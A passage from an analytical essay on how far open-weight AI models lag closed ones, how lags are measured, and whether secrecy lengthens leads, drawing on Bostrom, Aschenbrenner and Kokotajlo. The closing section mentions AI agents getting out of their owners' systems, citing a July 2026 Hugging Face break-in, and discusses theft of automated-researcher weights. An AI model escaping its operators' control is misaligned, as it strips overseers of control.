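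But labs don't have equal access to chips. The American leaders can spend far more, and American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies may buy. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Particle.news. If that is true, a lab can build a strong model without Nvidia chips, though the claim doesn't show how much more time or money this took.

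Published methods don't close a gap in computing power. If a closed lab has ten times as much compute as Moonshot, and both adopt a method that makes compute go 2.5 times as far, the closed lab still has ten times as much effective compute.

Open weights also help organisations with many chips more than those with few. Even at half a byte each, K3's weights would need about 1.4 terabytes, far more than any single chip can hold. Longpre and colleagues found the same inequality among ordinary users. Models downloaded in 2025 had a mean size of about 20 billion weights but a median of only 406 million, so a small group of users with powerful machines raises the mean.

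### When several labs use the same contractor

Data contractors hire people to write example answers and grade a model's output, so they see which skills a lab is working on and what it counts as a good answer. Both are part of the lab's training recipe. A contractor that serves several labs can expose this information about all of them at once.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were customers of Scale AI. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had kept thousands of pages about its customers' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The pages included instructions that Google had marked confidential, and they described how contractors were using ChatGPT's answers to improve Google's chatbot. Scale turned off public sharing and said it was investigating. There is no public evidence that a rival lab read the files.

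After Meta bought its stake in Scale that month, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale. Google and OpenAI had accepted a supplier that also worked for their rivals, but one that a rival partly owned was a greater risk.

In spring 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, another contractor for several leading labs, through a tampered version of LiteLLM, a free software package. Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. Companies throughout the industry use LiteLLM to connect their programs to different AI models, so labs that hire different contractors can still share a weak point.

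## How far behind the followers are

Rivals can hire a leader's staff, study its products and read what other labs publish. If these methods work well, followers should catch up quickly. Outsiders usually check by taking a follower's score and measuring how much earlier the leader first scored as high.

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Followers took much longer to match GPT-3, although OpenAI had explained how it built that model.

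### The spread of GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3's design in May 2020. Ben Cottier, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced the development of similar models in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022). DeepMind was the quickest to follow. It trained a larger model, Gopher, in November and December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI's paper, but did not announce it for another year. The South Korean company Naver announced its HyperCLOVA model a year after the paper. Outside researchers first got access to the weights of a model this large in May 2022, 23 months after the paper, when Meta shared OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3.

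Cottier ranked access to computing power as the main obstacle and engineering skill as the second. In Epoch AI's table of models, GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and OPT-175B about 4.3 × 10²³, so two years later Meta still used about 40% more computation than OpenAI to get a comparable model. BLOOM, a model of the same size that anyone could download, came out in July 2022. Hugging Face and a large group of volunteer researchers trained it on a French public supercomputer, using computing time that few such groups could have paid for themselves.

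A published design saved these followers some research, but they still needed the chips and the people to use it. Their lags of one to two years are the closest we have to a baseline from the open period, although one model is a small sample.

### How to count back

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the lag at release at 64 days. On 3 December he put it at 93 days, because the count grows by one day for each day without a better open-weight model.

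A lag measured like this grows steadily between releases and drops with each new one. Suppose open-weight labs release a better model every 90 days, each 60 days behind when it arrives. The lag grows to 150 days just before the next release and averages 105. Raschka's figures for older models are lags at release: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's figure of four months for early 2026 is instead an average over every day in the period.

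To allow for noise in the scores, Epoch AI also resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. It counts a follower as level with an older leader if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule shortens the measured lag, which would average six months instead of four if the follower's central score had to be higher than the leader's.

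The measured lag also depends heavily on which tests go into the score. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 report on open models put it about 16 months behind, counting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Raschka's figure of 71 days matches the gap since OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In October 2025 Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model in July 2024, which would make the lag zero.

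The three answers differ so much partly because the frontier barely moved in that period. GPT-4 scored about 126 on the ECI, and GPT-4o scored 128.4 fourteen months later. At that rate of roughly 0.17 points a month, an error of one point in Llama's score would shift its lag by almost six months. Noise is a much smaller problem for the lags of 2026 than for those of 2024, because the top score rose by 5.9 points in the five months between November 2025 and April 2026, and at that rate the same error would shift a lag by less than one month.

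### Two months or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran its own evaluation and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

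CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method that examiners developed for school tests. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

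Most of the gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks that CAISI used for V4 Pro. V4 Pro scored 32% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6. It scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles, and 44% to 60% on PortBench, which tests rewriting a program in a different programming language. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the three mathematics benchmarks. CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas, and the hacking challenges and the puzzles are each the only benchmark in their area. Together with PortBench, they account for half the total weight.

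Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object to how CAISI scored two of these. It estimated the hacking result from only part of the test and scored the puzzles by a different method from the public leaderboard. They also criticise CAISI and Epoch AI for testing coding skill in a bare set-up, with a command line and a fixed token budget, when developers train their models to work inside products such as Claude Code. They write that, judging by such benchmarks, models can't yet move a program from one programming language to another, but that Bun, a widely used tool, has already made such a move, with a million changed lines.

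Better set-ups would raise the scores of closed models too, so it's unclear from this objection whether the lag would grow or shrink. Brand believes open-weight models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead. One point in CAISI's favour is that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

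### Seven lags for GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives one result for all subjects and another for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking with 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, used four benchmarks of longer work such as programming and web research.

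| Who measured, and on what | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, on coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| yaroslavvb, on a general index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, on hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, on short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, on all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
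| Cloutier and colleagues, on longer work | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, on the simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

The lag is shortest by the developer's own figure and longest on the longest task. AISI considers its simulated-attack result the weaker of its two because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing over a long task.

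The measured gap depends partly on whether developers can see the test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of bug fixes, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, 6 points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it scored 42%, 36 points below. PortBench may be better at separating strong models. But a developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, so that its score overstates how well it handles unfamiliar work. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks and suggests that their developers tune more aggressively to public ones.

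In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, the best open-weight models trailed by roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The gap on the private benchmarks may be somewhat overstated. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark in the private group, which could have helped its models reach a given score early. Testers also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower these models' scores.

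A change of benchmarks can also look like progress. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind in May and GLM-5.2 six months behind in July. It tested both models on eight of the same benchmarks, and their scores were within about two points of each other on seven. On the eighth, a set of hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. Between the two reports, CAISI dropped the abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro did badly, and added a second hacking benchmark. Some of the two-month improvement probably comes from the change in benchmarks.

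### Hacking skills and other single subjects

Hacking has more separate estimates than any other subject, because governments want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download today's best attacking tools. Lyptus Research compared models by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time, and found open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using a version of the ECI for hacking. That version draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*).

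AISI's estimate of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. But AISI warns that the newer figure doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps it has seen. Kimi K3 had not matched them by July. The joint assessment by the two governments' institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that K3 reached step 17 on average in the same simulated attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a benchmark of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. The institutes did not convert this gap into months, and they could not have done so by counting back to models K3 had yet to match.

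Epoch AI tested whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trend lines to METR's data on the length of tasks that models complete half the time. Mozilla found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. In the same fit, the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year, which seems a good reason to doubt that the trends will continue. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

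Mozilla's 4.4-month lag also applies only to models running on large hosted systems. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip is 23 points below. Anyone running an open model on modest hardware is therefore further behind than any of these lags.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
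|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | public and private benchmarks separately | 4 to 6 months public, 8 to 10 private |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
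| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four subject areas | 6 months (4 for hacking) |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | longer work, such as programming | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | length of tasks, METR data | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
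| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

The last column can't be read as a trend because the methods differ from row to row. Even Epoch AI calculated its two averages differently. In 2025 it measured how long open-weight models took to reach each level of the ECI, while in 2026 it calculated the lag for each calendar day. The increase from three months to four is well within the uncertainty of the first figure, which ranged from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

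Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to pass each era's first closed model. GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed ahead for about 17 months after OpenAI offered it to developers, until Llama 3.1 405B passed it in July 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview stayed ahead for 8.5 months and Claude Opus 4.5 for 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag halves with each era.

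Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and these three depend on debatable choices. Raschka counts DeepSeek-R1 as catching up with o1-preview after 130 days. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 fell 12 points short of o1, so they counted DeepSeek as catching up only with its updated version of May 2025. For the third era, they measured the lag from Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their benchmarks. Starting from GPT-5.2 would have made the lag six months. They also still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, although K3 may score higher on their tests.

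In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Brand and Lambert report that the lag on the ECI has stayed between three and seven months since R1. A roughly constant lag of several months fits the evidence better than a steady fall or rise.

Extending a short trend has already failed once. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend in earlier lags on Artificial Analysis's main index and predicted that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. He used a different Artificial Analysis index, but this is unlikely to explain a three-month difference.

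### Leads among the closed labs

GPT-4, the first OpenAI flagship whose design the company kept secret, holds the record for the longest lead on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It led from March 2023 until late February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher. From then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI's table shows how quickly the lead changed hands during one winter.

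| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 | 49 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35, on 23 April. Each of these models beat the one before by less than two points, but Epoch AI's range for each score is about ten points wide, so some of the changes at the top may be noise.

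The seven weeks, or 49 days, also reflect release schedules as much as leads. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since the start of the third era, compared with every 120 days in the second and 213 in the first. A new flagship usually beats the last one, so no model can stay on top for much longer than the time between releases.

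Counting back also works for closed followers, and gives a better idea of the distance between them. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 with an ECI of 155.11, a level Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 62 days earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April with an ECI of 156.18, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed 56 days earlier. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, was 153 days behind by the same measure.

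OpenAI and Google hide their methods from Meta and Anthropic as well as from Moonshot, so secrecy can't easily explain why Moonshot was about three months further behind. Meta and Anthropic have much more computing power than Moonshot, and they can more easily hire people from rival labs in the same area. With only three followers, each scored with a wide margin of error, this comparison is suggestive at best.

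### The wait before release

Counting back starts on the day the leader releases a model, but the leader has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For Claude Mythos they assume a finish in mid-February 2026, which was 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If both companies' waits were known, the distance between them would be

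lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait

Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026, 175 days after Fable 5, the first closed model to score as high. If Mythos is essentially the model behind Fable 5 and finished training 114 days before Fable 5's release, and if Amazon held Ergo for 30 days before releasing it, then Ergo finished training 175 + 114 − 30 = 259 days after Mythos. That is about eight and a half months, compared with less than six between the releases. Raschka gives the same caution about his own figures, since labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

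Cloutier and colleagues also use the two waits to address the worry that open-weight models only seem to catch up faster now because closed labs spend longer on safety tests. If the wait was 218 days for GPT-4 and 114 for Mythos, it has become shorter, so it can't explain the apparent speed-up. The argument is sound, but it compares only two models, and one of the dates is an assumption.

Some models never get a public score. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if it has results on enough benchmarks, and it warns that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models. One example is the model that wrote the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026. Lab staff can use such a model for their own research long before a rival can measure it. The public lag therefore probably underestimates how far ahead the leading labs are, and outsiders can't say by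 how much.

### What the lags show about secrecy

On the simplest comparison, secrecy looks useless, because lags became shorter as the leaders became more secretive. OpenAI published GPT-3's design, and outsiders waited 23 months for the weights of a similar model. It withheld GPT-4's design, and by Epoch AI's count DeepSeek-V2 matched it after about 14 months. It withheld most of o1's training method, and DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in a little over four months.

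This comparison is inconclusive because too much else changed over those years. When Cottier studied GPT-3, the followers' main problem was getting enough chips. By 2024 Meta was able to use 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 1.8 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Other followers needed far less compute than the leader. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5, which scored less than two points higher and came out less than six months earlier. Better chips, better published methods and bigger budgets could all have shortened the lags while secrecy was lengthening them.

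More computing power doesn't guarantee a shorter lag either. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world, yet its Ergo model was about three months further behind than Moonshot's best model when Raschka compared them.

Followers can also train on the answers of the leaders' models, which they could hardly do in 2020, when OpenAI limited access to GPT-3. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, repeated the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's report called the claim "asserted, and unshown". If distillation does shorten lags, a lab could keep its training method secret and still lose part of its lead to followers who train on its model's answers. A short lag would then be weak evidence that the method had leaked.

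Followers look closer than they are when they tune their models to benchmarks and when closed labs hold back finished models, so part of the measured shortening of the lag may not be real. CAISI's private tests and the eight private benchmarks give lags of six to ten months, but those figures still leave out models the closed labs have finished but not released.

Nobody can adjust the numbers for these influences, because there is no comparison group. A fair test would need two leaders with similar models and resources, only one of which published its methods, and followers who tried to catch up with both. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold their main training methods. Meta came closest to being the open leader, but Llama was rarely at the front, and Meta changed course in 2026.

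Followers' released models trail the leaders' by three to ten months on most of these measures, so secrecy can have added roughly that much to the lag so far, at most. It has probably added less, because followers need time even when they know exactly what to do. DeepSeek's final pre-training run for V3 used 2,048 chips for almost two months, and further training and testing followed.

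## Whether secrecy would lengthen a lead

Measured lags can't show how much of a lead comes from secret ideas, but a simple formula gives a rough answer. Suppose better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of computing power by *g* every year, and rivals get each insight *T* years after the leader finds it. *T* is the leak time, and rivals always work with algorithms that are *T* years old. If *R* is the leader's computing power divided by a rival's, the leader's advantage in effective compute is

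*A* = *g*^*T* × *R*

If *g* is 3 and both labs have the same number of chips, a leak time of four months gives the leader an advantage of 3^(1/3), or about 1.4, and a leak time of twelve months gives it an advantage of 3. A rival can cancel the four-month advantage by using about 1.4 times as many chips. If the leader also has ten times as many chips, roughly the American leaders' advantage over many Chinese labs, four months of secrecy raises its total advantage from 10 to about 14. Secrecy would match the tenfold advantage in chips only if ideas stayed secret for 2.1 years.

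A follower can also make up such an advantage faster than the leak time suggests, because labs keep buying chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute behind frontier models grows about fourfold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a follower's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, enough to make up a factor of 1.4 in less than two months. A four-month leak time gives a four-month lead only if nothing except the algorithms is improving.

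### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure *g* by fixing a level of performance and estimating how much compute each year's best method needed to reach it. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition and found that a 2019 method needed 44 times less compute than a famous 2012 system to reach the same accuracy. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used more data and found a faster rate for image recognition. In 2024 Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute language models need to reach a given performance halves every eight months. Most discussion of the subject relies on this estimate.

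Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, assumes that compute efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of 3.2, each year.

| Estimate | Months for the compute needed to halve | *g* | Advantage from a four-month leak time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 9 (range 4 to 25) | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) | 1.4 (1.1 to 2) |
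| Ho and colleagues, text | 8 (range 5 to 14) | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.7) |
| Aschenbrenner, language models | about 7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

The estimates of *g* vary a lot, but under all of them four months of secrecy is worth at most a doubling of compute.

All of these estimates could still be wrong for today's labs. They measure how much compute a lab needs to reach a fixed score through pre-training, so they miss much of what labs gain afterwards, for example by teaching a model to write out its reasoning. Aschenbrenner counts such gains separately from his factor of 3.2. If rivals are also slow to get those gains, secrecy would lengthen a lead by more than the table shows.

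Other evidence suggests that ordinary insights are worth less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the progress that Ho's team had measured. They tested the main innovations of the period at small scale and estimated that these, together with others described in the literature, raised training efficiency less than 100-fold, out of a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing recurrent networks with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a four-month leak time gives an advantage of only 1.15-fold. Google published the transformer, but a lab that found a comparable innovation and kept it secret would have a far larger advantage.

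### If AI speeds up research

The formula changes a great deal if AI systems take over much of the research. If they make it *s* times as fast, rivals who are *T* years behind miss *s* × *T* years of progress at the old pace, and

*A* = *g*^(*s* × *T*) × *R*

With *g* at 3, equal chips and research running ten times as fast, a leak time of four months gives 3^(10/3), or about 39.

| Speed of research | *T* = 12 months | *T* = 4 months | *T* = 1 month | *T* = 12 days |
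|---|---|---|---|---|
| as now | 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 3 times as fast | 27 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 times as fast | 59,000 | 39 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

If the leak time shrinks in proportion as research speeds up, for example from four months to 12 days, the advantage stays at 1.4 however fast research goes. The dispute about secrecy therefore depends on whether leaks and imitation speed up along with research.

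The 59,000 figure is a reason to be cautious about the formula, because nobody knows whether algorithms can improve that much before they reach some limit. Research also needs chips for experiments, and AI can't speed up experiments as easily as it can write code. The figure of ten times is only an illustration, but some people expect a large speed-up soon. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028.

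The factor of 39 doesn't depend on leaks. Suppose two labs are four months apart and go through the same stages. The leader's research speeds up tenfold today, and the follower's will do so in four months. During those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace, while the follower makes only 4 months' worth. Including the original gap, the follower is now 40 months behind at the old pace. Once its own research speeds up, it can cover that in four months. The lead is still four months, but it now represents a 39-fold difference in efficiency.

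If the leader instead sells the AI system that does the research, the follower can rent it on the same day, both labs speed up together, and the original gap of four months shrinks to 12 days. On this reasoning, withholding that system would help the leader more than withholding any particular idea.

### Bostrom's case for long leads

Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for a reading group, that he expected a faster "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, to widen the gap between the leading project and the next one. In his historical examples, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. A project that began the climb just behind the leader could still be far less capable when the leader finished.

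Bostrom also thought a rival closely monitoring the leader might need months to change its approach. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader objected that a rival with the leader's code could simply run it. Another answered that the rival would first have to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's machines. Both points apply to current labs. Moonshot's attention software, for instance, runs at full speed only on Nvidia's chips.

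In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expected open development to put more developers near the front and make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. In the formula, openness brings *T* close to zero and leaves only *R*.

Secrecy also favours large labs over small ones. If every lab has to make all the discoveries itself, a lab twice the size of another has more than twice the chance of winning, because the smaller lab is likely to miss something essential. If labs share their ideas and the winner is whoever adds the last one, each lab's chance is roughly proportional to its size. Secrecy would then lengthen large labs' leads over small ones more than their leads over each other.

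Bostrom wanted leading developers to have some time to work on safety without losing their lead. He imagined a developer that needed six more months to build and test its safety controls after the AI was otherwise finished. If a less careful rival were two months behind, the developer would lose its lead by doing this work. But he thought openness about safety methods and a project's goals was plausibly good, and he saw a danger that secrecy could let a small group keep the benefits for itself.

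*Strategies for differential divulgation of key ideas in AI* also considers the time needed to turn ideas into a working system, which could be a few months or a few years. If the front-runner keeps its insights secret instead of publishing them, it starts that work before anyone else rather than at the same time as many other teams.

### Aschenbrenner's 10 to 100 times

Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default and thought that, if they could protect their algorithms, the advantage could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. At the rate of algorithmic improvement he assumed, an advantage that large requires secrets to take two to four years to leak. He compared this with American export controls on chips, which he guessed made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese labs. In his view, the government was accepting large downsides to impose that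 threefold handicap while the labs let secrets worth three times as much compute leak.

He thought the past was a poor guide for two reasons. Until about 2022 labs had published nearly everything, so rivals had the same basic recipe. Labs were also about to run out of text to train on, so he expected the methods that came next, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, to matter as much as the original language-model recipe had.

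DeepSeek published a working recipe for reinforcement learning about seven months after he wrote, and the best open-weight models have since stayed within a few months to a year of the leaders on nearly every measure. His forecast of a wide gap between American and Chinese labs has not come true so far, but he made it on the condition that the American labs didn't leak, and he thought they were leaking badly. The short lag could result from poor security, as he would expect, or from independent discovery, as his critics would, so the lag alone can't show who is right.

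He believed that labs could keep their secrets if they tried. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, but he thought only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He cited trading firms, which keep their methods private even though people there had told him that an hour's conversation could destroy a firm's advantage. The comparison gives his view some support but is not very close. Unlike an AI lab, a trading firm doesn't have to sell its model to the public, and an employee who takes a trading method to a competitor makes it less profitable for both firms. Two labs that use the same AI training method also each earn less from it, but the method still works just as well.

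Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that security slows research, arguing that a country does better to progress at 90% of full speed and keep its advantage than to go at full speed and have rivals steal everything. This works against a rival that only copies, because slowing the leader slows the copier too, but it works less well against a rival that does its own research. If stricter security lengthened the leak time by four months and slowed the lab by 10%, the lab would gain four months once but lose 1.2 months of progress every year. After about three years and four months, it would have been better off without the security, unless every competitor had accepted the same slowdown. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons and wants all American labs to accept the slowdown together.

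### Counting a lead in ideas or in months

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could pull far ahead without a sudden jump in AI, if progress were gradual but 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. He reasoned that a technological lead of 30 years was probably decisive during and after the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive at the faster pace, and leads of that length are fairly common. A single company could also hoard its ideas for the few years that a fast AI transition would take, whereas spies in the industrial age had decades and a whole economy to steal from.

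In January 2021 he withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. In his revised model, a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use, and it can either hoard each new idea or release it to everyone.

Suppose that all projects hoard their ideas, the leader has 100, the follower has 50, and each project's number of ideas doubles every year. The leader is then one year ahead. Three years later the leader has 800 ideas and the follower has 400, so the lead has grown from 50 ideas to 400 but is still one year. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating on the same motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart.

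Now suppose that most ideas are public. The leader starts 300 ideas ahead, and the follower gains 100 a year, so the follower is three years behind. Then progress speeds up tenfold, and the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 from public work and 100 of its own that it keeps secret. After a year, the leader is 400 ideas ahead. But the follower now gains 900 ideas a year from public work alone, so it can cover 400 in a little over five months. The lead has grown by a third in ideas but shrunk by about 85% in time. This is the case in Kokotajlo's comparison where a strong wind pushes both cars.

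He concluded that if a leader produces only a small part of general progress, holding a three-year lead through a fast transition is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been during the 20th century. He still thought that a company with 30% of the relevant research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage.

Two commenters on Kokotajlo's review objected to this more pessimistic view. One suggested that leaks and spying depend on social processes, which may not speed up as much as technology, so hoarding would become easier as research accelerated. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor but wasn't sure it was large enough. Another asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. He answered "Maybe" and added that his own model was "a bit janky". Data showing that decisive leads had become shorter as the world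 produced more ideas would support this objection, but he had none.

A third commenter suggested that ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Kokotajlo thought this was true but had not modelled it. It would tend to help followers, since they would still be working on easier ideas while the leader worked on hard ones.

### Researchers that can't change employers

Most of the known leaks involve people, and AI systems that do research would prevent some of these leaks. An AI system can't resign, join a competitor or discuss its work with friends. Its owner can read everything it writes, erase its memory after a task, and give each copy only the part of a project it needs. Strict compartments slow people down because they have to write and check summaries, which AI systems could do in seconds.

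The number of people who know a secret would also fall. By the earlier estimate, based on turnover at OpenAI, 200 people would keep an insight secret for less than four months on average, but five people would for about ten years. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that, even before full automation, labs have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. It expects that when a lab has an AI as good as the best people at every mental task, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff will know at first.

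At today's pace, efficiency improves by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 in three to nine months. If research ran ten times as fast, it would improve by a factor of about 16 to 3,800 in the same time.

Automated researchers also create new ways to lose a lead. Each human researcher knows only part of what a lab knows, but an automated researcher is a file of weights, and whoever steals it gets a research staff as well as the ideas. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of this file just before research takes off, which could let even a country far behind start its own rapid progress. AI agents also sometimes get out of the systems their owners run them in, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed. And two labs whose automated researchers learned from much the same text and published papers may well try the same ideas in the same order, which would make independent discovery quicker.

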